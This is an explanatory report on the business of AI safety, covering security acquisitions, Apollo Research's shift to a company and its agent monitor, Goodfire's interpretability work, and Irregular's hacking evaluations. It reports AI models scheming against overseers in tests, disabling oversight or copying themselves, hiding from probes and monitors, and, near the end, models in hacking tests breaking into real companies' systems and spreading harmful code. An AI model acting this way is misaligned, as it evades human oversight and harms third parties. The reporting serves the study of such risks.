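Robust Intelligence had the most academic origins. Harvard academics founded it in 2019, according to Sequoia Capital's *Robust Intelligence*, and Cisco had been an investor for about two years before buying it. Cisco planned to build the start-up's checks into its security and networking products, so that customers could screen their AI traffic as it passed through equipment they already had. The best argument for such deals is probably that a company that would never have looked for an AI guardrail may switch one on if it comes with the firewall.

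Palo Alto Networks paid a good deal to keep Protect AI's staff. Its annual report shows it issued $106.5 million in share awards to replace those they already held. It counted $27.1 million towards the purchase price and treated the other $79.4 million as pay for future work. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, became vice president of product for Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security platform (DBTA's *Palo Alto Networks Officially Acquires Protect AI*). By October 2025 Palo Alto Networks was describing Prisma AIRS as a single platform for checking models, red-teaming them, and protecting them in use. A single platform is convenient for customers, but a vendor that sells both tests and protection has an incentive to look hardest for the faults its own products can fix.

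CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* relayed an estimate well above the $190 million that Check Point later reported. Check Point's figure is better evidence of the cash it paid, though it may leave out shares or later payments to staff. Lakera's Zurich office was to become Check Point's global research centre for AI security, so at least this team was to continue doing research.

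F5, which sells software and equipment for managing network traffic, agreed to pay more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). F5 told its shareholders that the deal would have no material effect on its revenue. It was evidently paying more for technology, staff and future sales than for an established business.

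Office plans and job titles show that the buyers wanted to keep the staff, but not whether they can still publish their findings or whether they still work on problems no customer has asked about. Their new employers have little reason to pay for such work unless it leads to a product or improves the company's reputation.

Promptfoo's case is different because its buyer, OpenAI, makes models that Promptfoo tests. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier valuation of $119 million for the 23-person company. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Both companies promised to maintain the open-source tool, and Promptfoo's founders said it would still support models from many providers.

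These promises matter because a company can use Promptfoo to decide between OpenAI's models and a competitor's. The open code offers some protection because outsiders can inspect it and could continue developing it if OpenAI stopped. But OpenAI now decides which tests its staff write next, so it could keep the code open and still neglect a test that makes its own models look bad.

Security companies have kept buying start-ups, with more focus on agents. In May 2026 Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey, which makes AI gateways. These programs route and control the traffic between a company's software and the models it uses. IT Brief UK reports that Check Point has announced the purchase of Cyata, which helps companies find and control the agents running on their systems.

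### What customers pay to prevent

CalypsoAI's chief executive said businesses want to adopt AI quickly while reducing the risk of data leaks, unsafe outputs and compliance failures. OpenAI's list of risks for Promptfoo includes data leaks, attempts to override a system's instructions, misuse of an agent's tools, and agents that break company policy. Cisco's similar list adds tampering with training data. Each of these can cost the customer money or embarrass it publicly, which fits DSIT's finding that most buyers of AI assurance want to protect their reputation.

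Some of these products also protect people other than the companies that buy them. A guardrail that stops a bank's chatbot from revealing account details helps the account holders as well as the bank, and one that blocks instructions for a crime helps the potential victims. The interests of the buyer and the public overlap most where the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace to the company.

The overlap is smaller for misuse in general. A guardrail covers only the systems whose operators choose to use it. Someone planning a crime can download a model and run it without one, and no bank will pay to prevent that. A bank also has little reason to pay for research into whether a model might behave well in tests and badly later, unless it expects the problem in its own chatbot.

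Guardrails can also increase total risk by speeding up adoption. Cisco's customers had stalled AI projects over security concerns, according to CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*, and Cisco hoped the purchase would get them moving again. If a guardrail halves the risk of each project but leads a company to launch three times as many, the total risk rises by half. The extra projects may still be worth having, but a vendor's sales figures can't show whether the public is safer overall.

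Agents may bring customers' worries closer to those of safety researchers. A company that lets an agent make payments or change its records has a direct interest in knowing when the agent ignores instructions, so vendors have a commercial reason to study behaviour that once interested mainly researchers. Apollo Research, which became known for studying deception by AI models, now also sells monitoring for agents.

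## Apollo Research: from non-profit project to company

Apollo Research began in London in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers and no product. The group wanted to detect scheming, in which an AI model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. It had no charitable status of its own, so the non-profit Rethink Priorities acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations and handling legal matters on its behalf.

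Even then, Apollo Research was considering becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The founders said the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money they could raise and whether they could find a product that made AI safer. They preferred philanthropic or public funding because trying to maximise profits from audits or red-teaming would create "obvious perverse incentives". Apollo became a PBC in January 2026.

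### The conversion

In one kind of deception test at Apollo, a model receives a goal and then discovers while working that the people in charge want something different. It has a chance to switch off its oversight, copy itself elsewhere or alter data, and the researchers later ask it what it did. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its publications and tests, includes a December 2024 study of six leading models. Several of them were capable of scheming when the researchers pushed them strongly towards a goal.

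Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), from the same month, describes a group that had plenty of attention but only about nine months of money. It was looking for donors who would commit to recurring seven-figure donations. Its leaders spent so much time on fundraising that their technical work and management suffered. Governments and frontier developers were already paying for some of its work before the conversion, which brought in shareholders and a product.

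Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its research and tests was growing too fast for a non-profit to serve. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round, which nine other investors joined. Apollo did not disclose the amount raised. The new company hired an outside firm to value the non-profit's intellectual property and bought it at that price. Apollo had not yet decided what to do with the non-profit, but promised to spend the non-profit's remaining funds on the same mission. Philanthropy would continue to cover part of the cost of governance work and some research.

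### What Apollo sells

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which write and run software. If an agent fixing a bug tries to push a file containing a password to a public website, Watcher scores the action before it runs, blocks it and gives the programmer an explanation. Routine steps, such as reading a file, go through without interruption. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* stresses that developers work around security tools that slow them down. Another mode searches past sessions so a security team can find agents that ignored instructions or deceived their users.

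Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced Watcher in February alongside a partnership with Tailscale, a networking company whose gateway collects the records of a customer's agents. By December, Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* claimed that Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens a month for multinationals and for growing companies that build agents. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. If one programmer's agents use 50 million tokens in a working day, or about a billion a month, only 1,000 programmers are needed to reach a trillion. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how many customers Apollo has or what they pay.

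Customers can judge only part of what they are buying. When Watcher blocks a leaked password, the programmer can check the file and see that the alarm was right. But if an agent secretly plants a flaw in the code and Watcher misses it, the customer may never find out. Guardrails have the same weakness, but with Watcher, the failures customers can't see are the ones Apollo was founded to study.

### The case for "AGI safety products"

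Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gave his reasons for the change in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, including projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes such systems meaningfully safer and earns a profit. His examples include agent monitoring and Goodfire's interpretability tools.

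His argument starts with a prediction that AGI will come from a version of today's methods. He expects breakthroughs in memory and in learning after release, but thinks the basic design and training of models will stay much the same. If so, tools built for current agents should remain useful. Future models might reason in a form that people can't read, but they would probably still act through computer code, which a monitor can inspect.

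Customers' problems must also overlap with extreme risks. Companies will pay to stop a chatbot leaking private data, while the extreme risk is a model inside an AI developer that schemes against its overseers. Hobbhahn concedes that in many ways the two sets of problems don't overlap, but he thinks they do when both need the same method and it has not yet been developed. Once someone has built a monitor with reliable scores, for example, adapting it to a new kind of failure should be easy. Some defences also work against both dangers. Limits on which files an employee can open will restrict a misbehaving agent too.

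The case for taking investors' money rests on the cost of automation. Hobbhahn expects software to take over much of designing, running and improving safety tests, and estimates an organisation could spend $10–100 million on computing for this in 2026 or 2027. In 2023 Apollo was seeking $1.4 million to complete its first year's budget. He guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy on average, though he would like foundations to pay for more of this work too.

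Hobbhahn thinks that even if safety is going to be profitable, ordinary companies would provide it too late without help from people who care about extreme risks. A company that follows demand will respond to harm its customers have already suffered, but a catastrophe has to be prevented the first time. He adds that the people who best understand these risks mostly work at non-profits and frontier developers, so a newcomer interested only in profit would struggle to build good tools.

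Hobbhahn says that almost everything depends on whether lessons from the product carry over to the future systems he is worried about. If they don't, extra capital pays for work on the wrong problem, and starting early gains nothing. A rough formula for the safety work an organisation gets done is

$$S = R + tP$$

where $R$ is the number of people doing safety research, $P$ the number working on the product, and $t$ the share of product work that also helps with later systems. Suppose a non-profit has ten researchers. It becomes a company, moves four of them to the product and hires 16 more people to join them, which leaves six researchers and a product team of 20. If half the product work carries over, $S$ rises from 10 to 16. If only a tenth does, $S$ falls to 8. The break-even point is 20%.

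If all ten researchers had stayed in research, the organisation would have lost no research, even if the product were useless. Apollo's promise to expand its research and keep a separate product team therefore matters a great deal to the argument. But $t$ can also be negative if the product mainly helps companies deploy more dangerous systems sooner.

Apollo's research gives some reason to doubt that $t$ is high. Apollo once measured the simpler skills that scheming might require, and reported that the results had limited power to predict how models would do in its fuller scheming tests. The gap between those two kinds of test is much smaller than the gap between today's coding agents and AGI. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) also warns that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do, and that detection will get harder as models become better at recognising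 when people are watching. A monitor that has learned from clumsy mistakes may be little use against an agent that hides its actions.

There is better evidence that customers' problems overlap with those of frontier developers. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes two pilots in 2026 in which Apollo attacked the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI supply with their coding agents. Apollo found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitor and is helping to fix them. These monitors protect ordinary programmers, but a frontier developer would need something similar to supervise AI systems that do its research. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious AGI safety product, but admits that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

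### Being pulled sideways

Hobbhahn's main worry about his own proposal is that a company will get "pulled sideways" towards work that pays better and does less for safety. For example, a firm might start by selling safety tests to frontier developers, then make more general capability tests and training environments because the developers also ask for these and they are more profitable. Mercor's rapid growth suggests how strong the pull could be.

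The same thing could happen to a monitoring company, because a tool that records where agents fail can also help developers make those agents more capable. Or the company might find there are too few frontier developers to support it, and turn to large businesses whose problems have little to do with AGI.

Some research has no buyers. Hobbhahn thinks commercial pressure would harm theoretical research, such as mathematical work on how goal-directed systems behave, because a company would soon drop it for something with a clearer business case. He says much the same about research on how to govern AI, and would leave most of both to non-profits.

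He also worries about motivated reasoning, including his own. A founder can argue that almost any choice of profit over safety will help safety in the long run. For example, selling training environments might help the company grow and increase its safety budget, and its engineers might learn to build better monitors of every kind by monitoring ordinary software errors. Either argument could be true, but a founder who needs the money is badly placed to judge.

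One commenter on the essay recommended what Hobbhahn had warned about. The commenter argued that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, so founders should first build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more capital and a large team. This could work only if the founders, staff and investors of a profitable company all agreed to change direction again.

*Consider starting a for-profit company instead* treats drift as less of a concern because companies rarely make large changes of direction once they operate at scale. This argument gives little reassurance about a company like Apollo, which has only just raised its first round. It also doesn't account for a series of small changes that each look reasonable.

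*Don't default to nonprofit* makes a numerical case for companies. At a tax rate of 37%, a dollar given before tax is worth 59% more than one left over after tax, which favours charities. But if becoming a company gives an organisation an added 10% chance of growing tenfold, its expected size rises by 90%. This comparison assumes that a company's dollar does as much for safety as a charity's. If it does less than about 84% as much, the charity comes out ahead. The post advises founders to treat revenue as a proxy for their real aim, and warns that investors may not do the same.

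Critics expect that 84% to be hard to reach. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* argues that non-profits distort their work slightly to please funders, who usually want to improve the world, while companies distort it massively to please customers, who usually want something for themselves. It accepts for-profit safety companies but recommends that founders try a non-profit first. Apollo did roughly that, and its fundraising troubles show that a non-profit may not be able to raise enough money to continue as one.

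Another commenter on Hobbhahn's essay was also considering building monitors, and asked whether they improve safety or just make AI reliable enough to sell. The commenter suggested testing this by asking whether a developer that cared only about money would build the same thing. Apollo's side replied that monitors probably make commercial uses of AI more effective, but are unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people are already working on full-time. The commenter answered that better monitors would still make developing those models more profitable. Neither side tried to estimate the effect. The dispute closely resembles the one over RLHF, except that Apollo considered the objection before it began selling.

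### Who has drifted?

Both sides cite Anthropic as an example. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 to put safety first, and it is now one of the leading AI companies. Critics see this as proof that commercial safety organisations end up accelerating the AI race. Defenders point to the company's influence and to its refusal to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons when the US defence department demanded it, even though a $200 million contract was at stake.

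Neither argument settles whether Anthropic drifted. Its leaders have long argued that safety research needs access to the most capable models, so building them was part of the plan. Critics may think this was a bad plan, but that doesn't show that the company departed from it. Anthropic is also a poor guide to Apollo's future, because Anthropic sells powerful AI and Apollo sells ways of checking it. OpenAI started as a non-profit, so avoiding a commercial structure at the outset doesn't guarantee that an organization won't drift.

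The non-profit Luthien, which also works on coding agents, gave more practical reasons for becoming a PBC. It had joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies, and it found grants too slow for the market it wanted to shape. Such pressures can lead a group to become a company before it has shown that its product will help with later AI systems.

Apollo's record since January 2026 shows no clear drift towards capability work. Apollo lists ten assignments to test new models in the 17 months before the conversion, and six more between February and July 2026. Some findings were unwelcome to the developers. For instance, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. In one of the six later assignments, Apollo declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot easily interpret such a refusal, since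 it could deny a client a good verdict or spare it a bad one.

Since May 2026, Apollo has made testing current models its second priority, behind more basic research into how scheming arises, a change that customers did not obviously ask for. It has also continued its governance work, with plans for a Washington office in June, and in September it reported that Hobbhahn had testified about misaligned AI in the US Senate.

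Apollo's main loss is its interpretability research. In 2024 it wanted to become a centre for this work outside the frontier developers, and it thought most of the field was following those developers' priorities. Its website now lists science, monitoring and governance instead. Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who led the interpretability work, has moved to Goodfire, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. The loss may have had nothing to do with the conversion, and the company has traded for less than a year, which is too short to show whether it will resist better-paid work.

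### What the charter requires

A PBC's legal duties depend on where it registers. OpenAI and Luthien both chose Delaware, the usual choice in the United States. OpenAI writes in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission* that the company must balance the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public benefit. Delaware's statute defines the other stakeholders as the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit as the one stated in its charter, but it doesn't fix how much weight each interest should get. Directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal stake are safe from legal challenge unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

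Suppose a frontier developer offers a Delaware PBC $5 million for training environments, and the work would occupy half of its safety researchers. The directors could decline for the sake of the mission, and shareholders would be unlikely to win a lawsuit over the lost profit. The directors could also accept, reasoning that the money would pay for more research later. The law would do very little to stop them, even if such contracts drew the company away from its mission.

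Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not customers, former donors or the public, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or hire anyone to check it unless its charter requires more. Particle.news' *OpenAI Transforms For-Profit Arm into Public Benefit Corporation to Secure AI Funding* also notes the lack of independent enforcement. So the people who can defend the mission are investors, founders and employees, who all gain when profits rise.

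A US state's attorney general can act when someone misuses a charity's assets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) reports that this power gave officials a say in OpenAI's restructuring, which took months of negotiation. OpenAI's non-profit still oversees the company and was due to receive a stake worth roughly $130 billion. Apollo's announcement describes no such role for its non-profit.

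Some founders doubt that the legal form matters much. One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay pointed out that the head of an ordinary company can already justify unprofitable decisions as good for the business in the long run, and thought PBC status might put investors off slightly. Another, whose safety start-up is a PBC, replied that no investor had seemed to care.

Apollo has added safeguards of its own. It reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress. If the board grows to six, Apollo will reserve a second seat for a mission director. Either way, mission directors would hold a third of the votes, so the other directors could outvote them unless the company's rules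 also give mission directors a veto.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) covers money from clients. Apollo generally asks clients to pay a market rate, whereas METR, another leading evaluator, refuses payment from developers. Apollo won't accept fees that depend on the result, or separate grants and investments from organisations it tests. Employees with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation. In November 2026, Apollo announced a four-month pilot with six evaluators at OpenAI, so these rules will apply to closer relationships than before. They don't mention Apollo's own investors, who could hold shares in the developers it tests.

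## Goodfire: interpretability as a platform for sale

Goodfire, the San Francisco company that Lee Sharkey joined, sells the kind of research that Apollo gave up. It studies the internal computations of a customer's AI model to find out why it behaves as it does, then helps the customer change it. Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. Like Apollo, it is a public benefit corporation, but it started with venture capital instead of donations.

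Interpretability work requires access to a model's inner workings, so a bank that rents a chatbot from a developer can't use most of what Goodfire sells. The likely buyers are organizations that train their own models or adapt free ones. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (Goodfire, 2026) names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research non-profit, among the company's partners.

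### Reading and editing a model's activity

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. During training, the numbers come to represent whatever helps the model produce the right text, without anyone deciding what they mean.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build a probe for false statements, researchers collect true and false statements, record the model's activations on each, and fit weights that separate the two groups. The usual formula is

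$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights, $b$ an offset and $p$ the estimated probability that the property is present. Suppose a model has only two activations, 1.2 and 1.6, and the probe has weights of 1 and 0.5 and an offset of −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.5, so the probe gives an 82% chance that the statement is false. Probes cost very little to run because the model has already computed the activations, but they can only find what someone thought to look for.

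A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for properties that nobody has specified. Models seem to use many more concepts than they have activations, so each number plays a part in many concepts and means little alone. An SAE is a second, simpler network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and tries to rebuild each list of activations from just a few of them. It trains to minimise

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i f_i d_i$$

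Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt list (leaving out a constant that most SAEs add), $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is never negative. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises the use of features, with weight $\lambda$. Every direction has length 1, which prevents the SAE from reducing the second term by using longer directions at lower strengths.

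Suppose the SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are again 1.2 and 1.6. The SAE can rebuild them perfectly with the first two features at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or with the third alone at a strength of 2. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the two features and 0.20 for the single one, so training favours the single feature. A researcher or another language model labels that feature "pirate speech" if it is mostly active when the model talks like a pirate.

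The penalty on feature strength also distorts the result slightly. The SAE does best by setting the third feature to 1.95 instead of 2, because the small error adds less to the loss than the penalty on the last 0.05 would. In real models the errors are larger, and whatever the SAE fails to rebuild gets no label.

Researchers can edit the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations or subtracting it. In the example, subtracting (0.6, 0.8) halves the pirate feature. If the model then talks less like a pirate, the label is probably right. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model began mentioning the bridge in almost every conversation.

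SAEs assume that each concept lies along a straight line, but Goodfire's researchers now think many concepts form curved shapes. *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Balsam and McGrath, describes the researchers' shift towards studying these shapes.

### Silico and its results

Goodfire sells its methods through Silico, a platform whose AI agent plans and runs experiments on the customer's model and returns the results. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists Silico's tools, which include probes, SAEs and ways of tracing a behaviour back to the training data. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, businesses pay $1,000 per user per month for the platform, while projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost seven figures.

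In one of Goodfire's main results, its researchers trained a probe to detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, and used the probe's output as the reward in reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that this cut hallucinations by 58% without lowering scores on standard tests. Each intervention cost about a ninetieth as much as having another language model judge the text.

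These are the company's own figures. Before relying on them, a buyer should find out how the hallucinations were counted after training. A count by people who checked the facts would be much better evidence than a count made with the probe that supplied the reward.

The biological work has had more outside scrutiny. Goodfire studied Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA, and found features that match known biology, such as the stretches of DNA that code for proteins. The findings passed peer review and were published in *Nature*. Biologists had also mapped many of these structures by other means, so they could check the features without relying on Goodfire's tools, but no such map exists for deception in a language model.

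Goodfire also reports finding a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a model built by the company Prima Mente. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large general-purpose model. The finding's value will depend on how well the markers work in new patients.

### Choosing what a model learns

The hallucination work is part of a larger plan that McGrath sets out in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, hoping that their tests catch every problem. McGrath wants to watch what a model is learning from each example and intervene during training.

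His illustration is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at maths and also turn it into a permanent pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire scores each SAE feature by

$$a_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $f_i(t)$ the feature's strength at token $t$, and $g_t$ the direction in which training pushes the activations there. Suppose, for a single token, that the maths feature has a strength of 2 and the pirate feature a strength of 3, and that training pushes by 0.5 along the maths direction and 0.4 along the pirate direction. The scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so the text teaches pirate speech slightly more than maths. Goodfire's real breakdown also turned up lessons that nobody intended, such as starting sentences with "So".

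A developer could then keep the maths and discard the pirate speech. McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the pirate direction from each training update, fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. He prefers methods that don't encourage such workarounds. One he cites, preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, which leaves little pressure on the model to learn it. The developer removes the addition after training.

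If this worked reliably, it would help with a serious safety problem. Models sometimes learn broad bad behaviour from narrow examples, and developers can't anticipate every unintended lesson in a large dataset. A language model could check each lesson against written principles during training. McGrath admits that current techniques handle only relatively simple behaviours, and that the labels may go out of date as the model changes.

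### Would the tool still detect faults?

Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training so that they can use it to check the finished model. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) calls Goodfire's plan an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique". If a developer penalises bad thoughts that a tool detects, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the tool can't read. The post leaves open whether choosing among parts of an update avoids this problem.

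Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in every 1,000, and a probe catches 90 of them. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe catches only five. The model may now give about six deceptive answers, or it may still give 100, of which the probe now misses 95. The probe's readings are the same in both cases. A second detector that was not used in training and catches 80% of deceptive answers would find about four in the first case and 80 in the second, provided the training had not made it less accurate too.

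McGrath concedes that simple versions of training against a probe go wrong in this way. In its hallucination work, Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it read answers written by the model in training. The model in training could change the copy's activations only by writing different text. Goodfire says the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

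This is encouraging but covers a fairly easy case. A model that hallucinates can improve its score by leaving out a doubtful claim, which is what the developer wants. A scheming model might write a harmless-looking answer while planning something else, and a frozen copy given only the answer may have no trace of the plan in its activations.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends such experiments in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He argues that training usually takes the easiest route to a higher score, so if good behaviour is easier to learn than hiding, a tool can keep working even when a model could evade it. He says that he worked on a method for removing unwanted concepts during training, and that it seemed to "somewhat work". He worries more about refitting a probe every hundred steps or so, because this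 could teach the model to store information in a form that no probe can read.

Nanda also points out that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, so he sees no reason in principle not to train on a model's internals. A commenter replied that people who train on behaviour can still check a model's written reasoning, and then its activations, for hidden faults, but people who have trained on the activations have nothing further to check. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, and one may still work when another fails. He also doubts that interpretability is a dependable safety check yet, and says there is no lie detector for AI that he trusts.

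The closest precedents suggest different outcomes. One commenter noted that the reward models used in RLHF are basically probes on a model's last layer, and that training against them doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. Another cited OpenAI's finding that models can learn to disguise their written reasoning when training penalises it. Neither precedent shows what happens when training against probes deeper inside a model. Nanda lists this as an open question, along with whether researchers could fit a new probe after training against a frozen one.

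The commenters also disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. One expected developers to use any technique that looked useful until someone showed that it hid faults. Nanda thought outside researchers could easily test whether a technique did this. They could if the technique were public, but a company selling a training method may want to keep its details secret.

Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and saving slower, more thorough ones for the final test. McGrath acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. He says any solution would need extensive testing before a developer used it to train a leading model.

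### The investors and OpenAI

Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round, led by the venture firm Lightspeed. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to Dataconomy's *Goodfire garantiu US$ 50 milhões em financiamento da Série A*. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Yan-David Erlich of B Capital, which led that round, said he had watched thousands of teams track their models without understanding why the models behaved as they did (SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million*).

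Silico would need more than 8,300 users to bring in $100 million a year. One of Nanda's commenters could not see how Goodfire would profit unless it helped train the most capable models. Someone replied that profits might come from scientific discoveries, or that investors might be making a speculative bet after seeing the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. McGrath has argued that frontier developers would make poor customers, because there are very few of them and they could build the techniques themselves.

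The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders reportedly spoke with the startup several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

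A Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that an OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire's leaders reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. The account comes from unnamed people, and a price raised in talks is weaker evidence of a company's value than a signed offer.

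Goodfire's independence has commercial value. Several of Meta's competitors left Scale AI after Meta bought nearly half of it, and they would probably be just as reluctant to show their models' internals to a subsidiary of OpenAI. Goodfire already has ties to two competing labs. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up, and in November 2026 Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the placement looks a lot like contract work.

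### What customers ask for

In late 2025 Goodfire said its goal was a safe transition to a world with AGI. By May 2026 it said it wanted to make AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software. Goodfire's sales page for Silico, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises finding undertrained parts of a model, tracing failed predictions and making the model more capable, but does not mention deception or other dangerous behaviour.

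Wording on a website is weak evidence of what researchers do, but the published results suggest the same thing. Besides its work in biology, Goodfire reports using probes to stop a model from reasoning once it has reached an answer, which saved up to 68% of the tokens. It also reports improving a model that proposes new materials by about 30%. Customers can check these gains by counting tokens or testing materials. Missed deception would be much harder for them to spot, as with Apollo's Watcher.

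Goodfire has also continued to work on dangerous behaviour. In June 2026 it published a way to monitor whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which could help evaluators such as Apollo. It also plans grants and special prices for safety researchers who want to use Silico.

Some commercial uses may damage safety tools less than training aimed at safety does. Nanda guesses that using a model's internals to improve its coding style would do little harm to later audits, whereas training against deception could teach a model to hide it. Fixing the ordinary faults that customers care about could therefore be a fairly safe way for researchers to learn how these methods fail.

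Goodfire's research overlaps with work done outside companies. The non-profit FAR AI has also studied training with model internals, so customers didn't create the interest in that topic. Sharkey and his colleagues began breaking down a model's weights, rather than its activations, at Apollo before it changed from a non-profit to a company. He continued this basic research at Goodfire, which counts it among the methods it needs.

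Goodfire can also afford experiments that would strain most university groups, such as recording the activations of a trillion-parameter model. McGrath thinks the commercial plan gives the field a goal it has lacked, because researchers can measure whether their tools make training produce the behaviour they want. But a tool can improve behaviour without giving a correct account of what happens inside the model. Researchers who want to detect scheming need a correct account and would have to test for it separately, for example by planting a hidden goal in a model and checking whether the tool finds it.

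## Irregular: paid hacking tests that reached real systems

Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, has built its business on selling to frontier developers, which McGrath thought would make poor customers for Goodfire. It tests how well their unreleased models can hack. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reported that their models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests.

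### What the developers buy

Irregular builds a simulated company network and hides a piece of information, called the flag, on one of its machines. The developer's model receives a fictional scenario and tries to reach the flag by whatever route it can find. For the test, the developer removes the filters that would normally block hacking, to see what the model could do without them. The results help the developer decide what safeguards the model needs before release. If an old model completes two of 20 scenarios and its successor completes 11, the developer might offer the new one only to security firms at first.

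Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from August 2026, says a typical job involves at least thousands of simulations. Irregular runs them on the model due for release and usually on an older one for comparison, and normally delivers the results within 48–72 hours.

Developers have good reasons to buy these tests instead of building them. Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied environments than it could make alone, and an independent assessment. Using the same specialist can also make developers' results comparable. If two developers each build their own network, one model may score higher just because its network was easier to hack. If both rent the same network, any difference in scores probably comes from the models.

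Irregular was previously called Pattern Labs, according to ComplexDiscovery. It raised $80 million in a round led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Sequoia had praised the "unprecedented access" Irregular gains by working inside frontier developers. Competitors would find that access hard to get, but Irregular keeps it only as long as a handful of clients are satisfied.

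### The disclosures

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its records of hacking tests on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, all in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that the models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

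In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Another model, Mythos 5, put harmful code online, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

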